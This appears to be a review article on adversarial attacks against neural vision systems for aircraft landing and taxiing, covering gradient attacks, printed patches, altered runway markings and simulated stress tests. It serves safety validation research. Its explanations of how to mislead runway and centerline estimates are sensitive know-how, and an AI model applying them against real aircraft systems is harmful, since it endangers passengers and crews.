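# Adversarial examples and physical attacks on learned aircraft vision models

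## Learned vision on aircraft and how adversarial examples work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. A change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Similar neural networks can now locate a runway in a camera image, measure how far an aircraft is from a taxiway centerline, and detect other aircraft in the sky. If a flight control system uses these outputs, an altered image can send the aircraft off course.

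### From the camera to the controls

On a landing approach, the vision system estimates the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage chain modeled on a design by the Swiss company Daedalean. An object detector first draws a box around the runway. A second stage finds keypoints inside that box, typically the four runway corners. The last stage computes the pose from the corners, and it can do this with ordinary geometry (the Perspective-n-Point calculation) and no learning. Each stage depends on the one before it, so a badly placed box can cause errors in the corners and the pose.

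LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset of runway images, and its second version gives a fair idea of what such a network has to handle. It covers the approach from 6,000 meters to 280 meters before the runway threshold, up to 3 degrees left or right of the ideal path. Its roughly 110,000 synthetic images come from five virtual globes and flight simulators. All the images show good weather because some of these tools cannot render anything else.

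Taxiing needs less geometry. The TaxiNet family of research networks takes one image of the pavement and outputs the cross-track error (the sideways distance to the centerline) and the heading error. In detect and avoid, the third task, the system searches for an intruder that may fill only a few pixels, tracks it from frame to frame, judges whether the paths conflict, and commands a maneuver. Drones have additional tasks, such as following a moving target or estimating their own motion from successive frames (visual odometry).

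In all of these, a camera feeds a network, the network's output feeds an estimate of the vehicle's state, and a controller acts on that estimate. The vehicle then moves, which changes the next image. Engineers call a test that includes this feedback a closed-loop test. Feedback changes how errors affect the aircraft. If an attack adds a constant 2 meters to the estimated cross-track error, a controller that drives the estimate to zero will steer the aircraft 2 meters off the centerline and hold it there while the instrument reads zero. A random error of the same size that changed sign from frame to frame would mostly average out.

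### What flies today

Some aircraft already land themselves, but published descriptions of how they do it involve no learned vision. Garmin's Autoland takes over when a pilot is incapacitated. By October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft of 15 models (Comoglio, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Reaches 2,500 Aircraft Across 15 Models*). Aircraft approved with Autoland in 2026 include a business jet (Daleo, 2026, *Embraer's Autoland-Equipped Phenom 300EV Obtains Triple Certification*) and a single-engine turboprop (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*).

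Garmin's original Autoland design requires a runway that has a GPS approach with lateral and vertical guidance, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. The magazine Twin & Turbine reports that Garmin first tried GPS alone for the last seconds before touchdown, got results that varied with signal quality, and added a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground by radio echo. For the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, whose Autoland was approved in September 2026, Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*, lists weather, aircraft status and navigation data as the inputs for choosing an airport and a route, and mentions no camera. If the newer installations keep the original landing sensors, a misleading pattern on the runway cannot affect their guidance.

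Of the uses of learned vision on aircraft, traffic detection has come closest to certification. PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the US avionics maker Avidyne, uses cameras to look for other aircraft. Hughes (2023) reported in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* that Avidyne was aiming for approval by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that year. AIN (2025), an aviation trade publication, gave the expected date as the end of 2025, with two of four audits complete. These are forecasts, and the first one slipped, so they are weak evidence about PilotEye's present status. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, says PilotEye is meant to back up existing traffic-avoidance systems by scanning for things like birds, gliders and parachutes and alerting the pilot.

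Landing guidance and taxiing are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance lists a visual landing system and camera-based automatic taxiing among its use cases (AIN, 2024). Daedalean's landing system falls in an EASA category for software that assists a human. A photograph in Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* shows the company testing the system in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet, with the output on a tablet.

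Regulators have approved at least one neural network for use on board, though for a different job. In December 2025 Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC, announced that it had approved an Embraer system that warns pilots when the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway. The network is small, its weights are frozen, and it cannot act on the controls. ANAC's description mentions no camera. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a network that recommends a cruising altitude.

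None of these records shows a learned vision system with approval to control a crewed aircraft. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed assistance to aircrew among the uses "being explored". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept no machine learning at the two highest assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Many small drones, however, fly without the kind of approval that an airliner needs, and a learned tracker can steer one directly. For crewed aircraft, evidence about attacks therefore has to come from research networks, simulators and recorded footage, which can show how a type of model fails but not how often a fielded product would fail.

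### Adversarial examples as an optimization problem

Write an image as a long list of pixel values $x$, and the model as a function $f$. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, define the attacker's problem as a search for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the output:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

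The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The common choices are $L_0$, which counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$, which is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers use these norms to approximate what a person would notice, but the approximation is rough. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large $L_2$ distance even though nobody would notice the shift.

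The condition $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$ suits a classifier. Almost any perturbation slightly changes the output of a network that estimates a distance or an angle, so the useful condition for aircraft is $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the largest error the operation can tolerate.

In practice most attacks turn the problem around. They fix a budget $\epsilon$ for the change and look for the worst error within it:

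$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss on a fixed set of images. An attack instead changes the image to raise the loss, leaving the weights as they are.

The quickest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single step. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one number per pixel: how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small perturbation the loss is approximately

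$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \, (\nabla_x L)_i$$

Each term in the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ uses the whole budget and has the same sign as its gradient entry. This gives the attack directly:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient each time:

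$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^k), y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ clips every pixel to stay within $\epsilon$ of the original and within the valid pixel range. Researchers usually start the search from a random point inside the budget and repeat it several times.

A model that withstands the one-step method may still fail under the iterated one, so testing a defense only against the one-step method gives weak evidence of robustness. Even a failed iterated attack does not prove that the model withstands every perturbation within the budget, because the search is local and can miss one that works.

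### How tiny changes add up

A linear model that scores a four-pixel image illustrates the mechanism. Its score is $s = w \cdot x$, where $x$ holds the pixel values and the weights are $w = (0.5, -0.3, 0.2, -0.4)$. To raise the score, the attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. If each pixel may move by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score rises by $0.01 \times (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.014$, a negligible amount.

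Now take a grayscale image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the resolution of the LARD images, and make the weights much smaller: each is either $+0.001$ or $-0.001$. Let the attacker move each pixel by only $1/255$, a single brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. There are 1,048,576 pixels, and the attacker has chosen every change to push in the same direction:

$$\Delta s = 1{,}048{,}576 \times \frac{1}{255} \times 0.001 \approx 4.1$$

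Suppose the model converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, and the clean image scores $-2$, a probability of 12%. The attack raises the score to about 2.1 and the probability to 89%.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on this model. If each pixel moves up or down by one level at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.004. A deliberate perturbation of the same size changes the score 1,024 times as much, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. Even a long test with sensor noise therefore gives little information about what a deliberate perturbation of that size could do.

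Guesmi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a change of 0.5 per pixel takes a classifier from 12% to 82%, and they trace the explanation to work by Goodfellow and colleagues. The argument is that real networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough over small distances for the same accumulation to occur. Researchers have not agreed that this explanation is complete. Another explanation is that the training data covers too few of the features a model will encounter, which leaves its decision boundary poorly placed where data is missing.

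### Patches and changing viewpoints

A perturbation spread over every pixel is a digital attack: the attacker has to get between the camera and the network. In a physical attack the attacker can change only the scene, the light or the sensor, and has to accept whatever image results. The standard tool is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern that a person can print or display. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the attacked image as

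$$x' = (1-p) \odot x + p \odot \delta$$

where $p$ is a mask with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, $\delta$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The size budget is gone. Inside the mask, the pattern can take any color that a pixel can hold, and outside it the image stays as it was.

A pattern that works in one photograph will usually fail in the next, because the camera has moved or the sun has gone in. Expectation over transformation is the method for dealing with this. The attacker optimizes the pattern's average effect over many conditions:

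$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\left[\log M(y_t \mid A(\delta, x, l, t))\right]$$

$A$ applies a transformation $t$ to the pattern and places it in image $x$ at location $l$, and $M$ is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's desired output $y_t$. In each round, the computer picks a random background, location and transformation, inserts the pattern, calculates the gradient and adjusts the pattern slightly. Sharma and colleagues name rotation and scale as transformations. The average can also include changes in brightness, contrast and blur, as well as a printer's color errors.

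A pattern that must work across views is usually less effective in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone. It also has to be large in the image. Sharma and colleagues report that patches against object detectors became less effective as the distance between patch and object grew, and that larger patches worked better.

An approach to land is a hard case by this standard. As the aircraft closes from 6,000 to 280 meters, the apparent width of an object near the runway threshold grows about 21-fold. With the 60-degree field of view in LARD's sample scenario, an object one meter across spans about a seventh of a pixel at 6,000 meters and about three pixels at 280 meters. At the longer distance, the object is too small in the image to show a pattern, however well the pattern is optimized. Taxiing is different because the camera stays within meters of the pavement.

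Most of the evidence on physical attacks comes from settings other than aircraft. Guesmi and colleagues reviewed 94 attacks on tasks that include traffic-sign recognition, face recognition and the detection of people and vehicles. The tasks they list do not include runway detection or taxiway tracking.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Both gradient methods assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters and can calculate $\nabla_x L$ exactly. A black-box attacker can at most send the model images and read its outputs, or attack a substitute model. Attacking a substitute relies on transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also misleads another. This often works even when the architectures differ, because models that learn the same task can share weaknesses. The term "gray-box attack" has no settled meaning. Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer attacks,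 while Sharma and colleagues use it for attacks that train a pattern generator using the victim model and then no longer need that model.

White-box results are the right ones for measuring a model's worst case, but they overstate what an outsider could do. Transfer rates vary greatly with how closely the substitute model resembles the target. This complicates aviation research. Bougacha and colleagues note that most earlier papers on vision-based landing released neither their model weights nor their code. Experiments therefore tend to use either the few open models or networks that the researchers trained themselves, so it remains partly uncertain how well the results carry over to proprietary systems.

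Attackers can also compromise a model during training by corrupting its data or planting a hidden trigger. These attacks need access to the developer's data or training process and call for different defenses. The attacks discussed here target a finished model.

Surveys usually divide attacks into untargeted ones, where the attacker accepts any wrong output, and targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular output $t$, so that $f(x+\delta) = t$. For a system that detects and locates objects, it is more useful to classify attacks by what happens to the object in the output.

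- The model can miss it. The detector reports no runway, or no intruder. On approach, the lost output is at least noticeable, and a crew or a monitor can break off the landing. In detect and avoid, a missed intruder produces the same output as an empty sky.
- The model can invent one. A phantom aircraft may trigger a needless maneuver, and a phantom runway competes with the real one.
- The model can misplace it. The runway is in the image and the detector finds it with high confidence, but the corners are a few pixels off, and the pose inherits the error.

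Classifiers and detectors call for different attacks. Sharma and colleagues explain that patches made for classifiers usually fail against detectors, because a detector proposes many candidate regions and the patch has to affect more than one of them. DPatch, an early patch for detectors, therefore attacked the position of the boxes and the class labels together. It also illustrates the gap between digital and physical results, because its optimization did not keep colors within the range that a pixel can hold, so the resulting pattern could not be printed.

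Misplacement is the hardest of the three to catch from the network's output alone. A missing runway leaves a gap in the data, and a phantom aircraft may flicker or move in ways that no aircraft could. But a runway that appears slightly left of its true position looks like a normal detection, and the flight controller will steer the aircraft toward it.

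## Attacks on runway detection and landing position estimates

Missed, false and misplaced runways arise at different steps of the landing pipeline and affect the position estimate differently. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, write the steps as a chain of functions. For an image $x$, the detector returns a list of $M$ candidates,

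$$g(x) = \{(b_m, c_m, K_m)\}_{m=1}^{M}$$

where $b_m$ is a box around a possible runway, $c_m$ is the confidence score, and $K_m$ holds the image coordinates of the four corners. The software keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, provided that it reaches a threshold (0.25 in their tests). It then pairs the four corners with their known geographic positions and runs the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) calculation to get the position of the camera.

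Their detector, YOLOv8-Pose, produces boxes and corners in one pass instead of cropping the image to the box first.

### Detecting the runway

On clean images, a detector usually finds the runway but is less reliable at drawing a precise box around it. Bougacha and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 detector and measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that missed runways and false detections both lower. The detector scored 0.97 when a predicted box needed an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 to count as correct, meaning that the predicted and true boxes shared at least half of the total area they covered. It scored 0.81 when the required IoU was 0.75.

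In a three-stage pipeline, an inaccurate bounding box can leave a runway corner out of the crop, and the next network may still return four corners. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) use a network that computes each corner as a weighted average of positions in the crop. This network returns corners for any image, with or without a runway, so they built a separate classifier to flag crops that contain no runway corners.

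*VerifIoU* (2024) calculates how much box overlap (IoU) a toy runway detector is guaranteed to keep when the brightness changes slightly. For a change of 0.002 (half a brightness level in an 8-bit image, if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the guaranteed IoU fell as low as 0.34 on one approach, and the detector was unstable when the aircraft was too far away. The 0.34 is a lower bound, so the true worst case may be milder.

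Runway detectors also miss runways when there is no attacker. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a search for such misses in a flight simulator, over glide slopes from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles.

### Choosing among candidates

At an airport with parallel runways, several detections can be correct at once, and the aircraft follows the one with the highest confidence score. Suppose the intended runway scores 0.82 and its neighbor 0.80. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.03 reverses their order without removing either detection. The solver then matches the neighbor's corners with the intended runway's coordinates. If the two runways have the same dimensions and lie side by side, 300 meters apart, the estimated position jumps 300 meters sideways. A controller that steers the estimate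 back to the centerline will line the aircraft up with the wrong runway.

This failure is abrupt because a perturbation can grow with little effect on the estimated position until it flips the order of the scores. The failure also can't be detected from the geometry, because the corners belong to a real neighboring runway. A taxiway or road could also become a false candidate, though its proportions would probably fit the runway's coordinates less well.

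Valentin and colleagues report that about 64% of the images in the training dataset, the second version of LARD, come from airports with parallel runways, and that without more information the network would have to guess which runway to locate. They therefore paint a small colored block in one corner of the image, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the center. They suggest that a flight-ready system could supply the choice through a separate input. An attacker who can change only pixels would then be unable to alter it.

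Other aircraft systems can detect a wrong choice. The landing system in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tracks the runway's corners from frame to frame, checks whether the runway is the expected one, and compares the result with GPS and the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio beams from the ground.

### Locating the corners

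The weighted average in the network of Valentin and colleagues has a weakness of its own. The horizontal coordinate of a corner is

$$\hat{u} = \sum_p \alpha_p u_p$$

where $u_p$ is the horizontal position of image region $p$ and the weights $\alpha_p$ add up to 1. If 95% of the weight lies on the true corner and 5% on a similar-looking mark 40 pixels to the right, the estimate moves by $0.05 \times 40 = 2$ pixels. A false runway has to beat the true one's confidence score before it has any effect on the choice of candidate. A false corner only needs to attract a small share of the weight.

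Errors of this size are normal for this network, which had a median corner error of 1.9 pixels on unaltered test images. The mean was 4.4 pixels because the corners in some images were hidden or partly out of frame.

### From pixels to meters

The PnP solver looks for the camera position $p$ and orientation $R$ that best explain the corners. In the form that Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, give, it solves

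$$\min_{p,\,R} \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left\| y_k - \text{project}(\xi_k, (p, R)) \right\|^2$$

Here $y_k$ is the location of corner $k$ in the image and $\xi_k$ is its real position. The solver adjusts the pose until the projected corners lie as close as possible to the ones the network found. The solver is not learned, so no pattern can affect it directly, but the solver can turn a small corner error into a large position error.

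The width of the runway shows why. A runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears $w = fW/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a 45-meter-wide runway at 3,000 meters is 45 pixels wide. If the network gets the width wrong by 2 pixels, the distance estimate shifts by about

$$\Delta d \approx d \cdot \frac{\Delta w}{w} = 3{,}000 \times \frac{2}{45} \approx 133 \text{ meters}$$

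More exactly, the estimate is 140 meters too far if the runway looks too narrow and 128 meters too near if it looks too wide. The error grows with the square of the distance because $w$ shrinks with distance. It also depends on the camera's focal length, which is only about 887 pixels for the 60-degree view in LARD's sample scenario.

| Distance | Runway width, 3,000-pixel focal length | Shift from a 2-pixel error | Runway width, LARD sample camera | Shift from a 2-pixel error |
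|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 135 px | 15 m | 40 px | 50 m |
| 3,000 m | 45 px | 133 m | 13 px | 450 m |
| 6,000 m | 22.5 px | 533 m | 6.7 px | 1,800 m |

Sideways errors are much smaller. If all four corners shift 2 pixels to one side at 3,000 meters, and other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, the first camera's estimate moves by 2 meters. This agrees with the rule of thumb in the 2026 paper by Valentin and colleagues that corner errors above two pixels can produce pose errors of hundreds of meters, mostly along the track.

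A real solver uses all four corners, so the runway's length also constrains the answer. The 2025 paper by Valentin and colleagues shows a natural error that placed the far end of a runway 184 meters too close. For the first camera, 3,000 meters out on a 3-degree path to a 3,000-meter runway, that error would be two or three pixels. No pose fits both the correct near corners and the false far ones, so a check adapted from satellite navigation's RAIM can reject the image. The check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) finds that the bound on undetected position error grows in proportion to the corner noise.

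A landing system may filter the position estimate before it reaches the controls. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) describes an Airbus system in which a Kalman filter combines the estimate with data from other navigation sensors, giving it more weight when its predicted uncertainty is low. A wrong estimate therefore does more harm when its predicted uncertainty is low. On a foggy approach to Charlotte, the model failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainty did not consistently reflect the failure. This happened without an attack, and an attacker could try to keep the predicted uncertainty low while making the position estimate wrong.

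### A search for the worst roll and contrast

Theau and Ducoffe tested the detector and solver together. They took 100 random images from the second version of LARD and searched for the camera roll and contrast that maximized the position error. Rolling a camera about its viewing axis does not change its position, so a perfect corner detector would lead to the same position estimate at every angle, and any extra error comes from the network.

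They compared three search methods. The gradient attack, APGD, is an automated version of projected gradient descent. For this attack, they replaced the usual PnP solver with a differentiable one to calculate how the position error changes with the roll angle. Random search tries random values within the allowed range. GeoRobust, which needs only the system's output, divides the range into smaller regions, tests each one, and keeps dividing those that could still contain the worst case.

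The main measure was the survival rate, the share of images on which the position error stayed within 1,000 meters. When only roll varied, GeoRobust produced the lowest survival rate at every limit from ±2 to ±30 degrees, and the gradient attack did no better than random search. When contrast also varied, the gradient attack did worse than random search. GeoRobust reduced the survival rate to nearly 0% at the widest setting, which allowed 30 degrees of roll and contrast factors from 0.4 to 2.5.

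In a milder and more informative setting, with roll limited to ±10 degrees and contrast to factors between 0.7 and 1.4, GeoRobust pushed the median error past 1,000 meters within two seconds of computing per image, while the gradient attack leveled off at around 500 meters. GeoRobust's result means that at least half the images had a combination of changes within fairly ordinary limits that made the estimate fail. However, the added roll comes on top of any roll already in the image, so the total could exceed 10 degrees.

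Gradient methods do badly here because the search covers only one or two parameters, not a million pixels. The effect of roll has many local peaks and sudden jumps, so the slope at 3 degrees is a poor guide to the effect at 12. The substitute solver may also have contributed. Its median error on clean images was close to that of the standard solver (238 against 201 meters), but outliers raised its mean relative error to 58.6%. Theau and Ducoffe attribute the gradient attack's failure to the shape of the problem, not the solver. Either way, a developer who tested this pipeline only with the gradient attack would have overestimated its robustness.

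Within about 2,600 meters of the runway, about 15 degrees of roll brought survival below 10%. Farther out it took around 30 degrees, although the same pixel error is far more harmful there. The likely explanation is the training data, LARD, which limits roll to 30 degrees beyond 4,500 meters, 15 degrees between 4,500 and 2,500 meters, and 10 degrees closer in. A network trained on it gets images of distant runways at steep roll angles but hardly any of nearby ones. This explanation fits less well between 4,500 and 2,500 meters, and Theau and Ducoffe do not test it. If it is right, training on steeper roll angles at short range might remove much of the weakness.

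Some features of the test make the failures hard to interpret. When the detector missed the runway or returned fewer than four runway corners, the researchers assigned an error of 5,000 meters. The survival rate therefore doesn't separate failed detections, which a crew could notice, from wrong position estimates. The researchers also filled the empty corners of each rotated image with mirrored scenery, which a camera on a banking aircraft would not see.

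GeoRobust's convergence guarantee holds only if the same candidate ranks highest throughout the search, so it does not cover cases where the top candidate switches to another runway. The method ruled out more than 80% of the search range within ten rounds, which could leave only the remainder for slower, exact methods to check.

No attacker on the ground can roll an aircraft's camera, so the study is best read as a search for dangerous natural conditions. It also treats each image separately, whereas *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea in closed-loop simulation. The researchers connected a camera-based estimator and a controller to a simulated Beechcraft Baron, then used a search tool to look for landings that violated the specifications.

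### How much error a landing can tolerate

Theau and Ducoffe call 1,000 meters the critical safety boundary but do not derive it from a landing requirement. An estimate can meet this limit and still be useless for landing, because 1,000 meters is a third of the length of a 3,000-meter runway and more than the remaining distance in the last kilometer of the approach.

The pipeline was also imprecise on clean images, with a median error of 201 meters, or 5.9% of the distance, across 1,000 images. The median error was still 70 meters when the labeled corners replaced the network's, so part of the error probably comes from the labels, the camera model or the solver. With LARD's sample camera, an error of 201 meters at a distance of 3,000 meters corresponds to a change of less than one pixel in the runway's width in the image. The worst-case search made the position estimate about five times worse.

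The effect of a 201-meter error depends on its direction. If the runway only looks too small, the estimated position moves back along the line of sight and the direction to the runway stays correct. A controller that follows angles would barely react. A system that calculated the correct height from the estimated distance and compared it with an altimeter reading would be off by about 10 meters on a 3-degree path, or 52 meters if the error were 1,000 meters.

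There is much less room sideways, since the edge of a 45-meter-wide runway is 22.5 meters from its centerline. The 1,000-meter limit ignores this difference because it applies to the straight-line error in three dimensions. The jump to a parallel runway 300 meters away would fall within the limit and count as a survival.

### Patches and altered markings

No one appears to have published a test of an adversarial patch, digital or printed, against a runway detector. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) attacked LARD images with digital methods, but not with patches. Theau and Ducoffe left out the one method in their standard attack suite that alters small areas of the image, because it does not resemble camera motion. The effects of patches and altered markings on a landing system therefore have to be inferred from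 how the pipeline works.

A patch exploits the details of a network's weights and usually looks meaningless to people. Altered markings show the camera a plausible but false runway, so a network could process them as its developers intended and still produce a wrong output. Valentin and colleagues found features in their network that respond to threshold markings, pavement edges and horizon lines. About 82% of the network's reliance was on features that appeared at similar rates in all four image sources they used. That is encouraging for normal operation, because the network relies mostly on the runway itself and less on the style of a particular simulator. It also means that changing the markings would affect the features that matter most to the output.

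Hidden markings would mainly affect detection. LARD includes only runways with painted threshold bars, so a network trained on it has no examples without them. The network's confidence might drop, or it might detect the pavement but misplace the runway's corners. An attacker could design a patch to cause the same drop in confidence.

If runway markings copied onto another strip of pavement made it score higher than the real runway, the position estimate would jump to that strip, as it does between parallel runways. The false strip would also need roughly the right proportions, or the solver would be left with large mismatches.

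False thresholds and edges would affect the corners. A second threshold line gives the network two plausible positions for the same corner, and a network that averages positions may place the corner between them. Edge lines that made a 45-meter runway look 40 meters wide would raise a distance estimate based on width from 3,000 to 3,375 meters. Changing only some corners would tend to produce an impossible shape, like the false far end in the 2025 study.

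The last step is vulnerable because it relies on stored coordinates, which have to match the paint on the ground. Bougacha and colleagues ran into a harmless mismatch of this kind. Their initial open database of runway corners was typically wrong by a few meters, and could be further off where maintenance crews had repainted the markings, so they had to recalibrate the coordinates for each image source. An error of a few meters is small compared with the effect of a two-pixel mistake at long range, but it is constant, so it does not average out.

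### Studies of aircraft seen from above

Several papers with "aerial detection" in their titles do test patches, but the patches are meant to hide parked aircraft or cars from surveillance cameras looking down at them. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally inserted patches into overhead images of airplanes. The detector's average precision was 94% with a small patch of random noise on each airplane and 38% with an optimized patch of the same size, so the drop came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the airplane. Patches beside the airplanes lowered the score only from 99% to 83%. They did not test a printed patch on a real aircraft.

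Later work moved toward physical tests. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) report drops in average precision of up to 88% in white-box tests and 85% in black-box tests. They confirmed the effect physically with scaled-down setups. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes trials with printed patches on and around cars, photographed from heights of about 40 and 60 meters.

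These studies show that patches can mislead detectors from the air, but a landing camera has a very different view. An overhead camera sees a flat pattern face-on and at a fairly steady size. On approach, the camera sees the ground at an angle of about 3 degrees, which reduces a flat pattern's apparent length to roughly a twentieth, and the distance keeps changing. The overhead studies also measure lost detections, without testing whether a patch can leave an object detected but shift its corners by two or three pixels.

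## Attacks on taxiway centerline tracking

Unlike most of the landing studies, studies of learned taxiing usually run the network, the steering and the aircraft together in a simulator, so they can show whether a wrong estimate takes the aircraft off the pavement.

### How TaxiNet steers

Boeing developed the original TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, for an experimental taxiing system, as Watson, Alur and colleagues report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). Researchers at Stanford University trained a far smaller version that is easier to analyze mathematically. Both versions estimate the cross-track error $\hat{p}$ and the heading error $\hat{\theta}$ from images taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing.

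A proportional controller then steers against both errors. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the steering angle in the standard test case as

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

With distances in meters and angles in degrees, an estimated offset of 1 meter produces 0.74 degrees of steering back toward the centerline. The aircraft then moves according to

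$$\dot{p} = v \sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi$$

where the speed $v$ is 5 meters per second and the distance $L$ between the front and rear wheels is 5 meters. The controller updates the steering angle once a second.

These equations show why a single bad image does little harm. Suppose the aircraft is on the centerline and one image makes the network output a 5-meter offset. The controller steers 3.7 degrees the wrong way for a second, which leaves the aircraft 16 centimeters off the line and pointing 3.7 degrees away from it. If the network's later estimates are correct, the aircraft drifts to just under 0.6 meters after four seconds and then returns. By contrast, the constant 2-meter error in the first section keeps the aircraft off the line for as long as the error lasts.

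An attacker needs to cause a sequence of errors, which is harder to plan than an error on a single image. A perturbation that works when the aircraft is on the centerline may have little effect when the aircraft is 3 meters to the left of it.

### Searching for the worst sequence

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) ran the founding experiment on such sequences in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They used the X-Plane 11 flight simulator to taxi a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan along a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Once a second, software cropped the camera image, converted it to grayscale and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels. A network with 32 hidden neurons turned the 128 pixel values into a rudder command.

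The network worked well on unaltered images. In 400 runs that started up to 5 meters from the centerline and up to 20 degrees off course, the aircraft was an average of 0.29 meters from the centerline after 20 seconds and never more than about a meter away.

The search for failures had two levels. Within each frame, the researchers used Marabou, a tool that proves statements about neural networks, to check whether changing each pixel by at most $\delta$ could change the rudder command by at least $\epsilon$. Marabou returns either an example or a proof that none exists, so repeating the check with different values of $\epsilon$ narrows down the largest possible change. Unlike a gradient attack, this procedure is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation to within a set tolerance. It also simplifies the rest of the search, which only has to choose the size and direction of the rudder change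 in each frame, a single number instead of 128 pixel values.

Across frames, a tree search tried different orders of pushes in the simulator and spent more time on the promising ones. The method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances $a_i$ that ends in failure:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}} \; \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} p(a_i) \quad \text{subject to failure at time } t$$

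Failure meant that the aircraft was more than 10 meters from the centerline. The probability $p$ is assumed to follow a bell curve, with small disturbances more likely than large ones. The resulting likelihoods do not estimate how often such disturbances occur at an airport.

| Largest pixel change (scale 0 to 1) | Result of the search with two pushes, left or right | Frames until failure |
|---|---|---|
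| 0.020 | Stayed within 5 m of the centerline | – |
| 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 0.028 | Left the taxiway | 26 |
| 0.035 | Left the taxiway | 21 |
| 0.040 | Left the taxiway | 11 |

A change of 0.028 is about seven brightness levels in an 8-bit image. The boundary between 0.027 and 0.028 is uncertain because, although Marabou finds the worst case for each frame, the tree search only samples the possible sequences and may have missed one that fails at 0.027. The search also started from a single position near the center.

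Random perturbations had much less effect. The researchers drew 5,000 per frame and applied the one that changed the rudder command most, but even at 0.035 the aircraft never went beyond 5 meters. Random noise can still violate a tighter requirement. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the shrunken images in 381 simulated runs that started 5 meters off the centerline. They could not confirm that the aircraft would be within 1 meter of the centerline 100 meters later with 90% probability. With their two methods, they could confirm this only for limits of 1.9 and 2.25 meters.

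### The pendulum and the gaps between dashes

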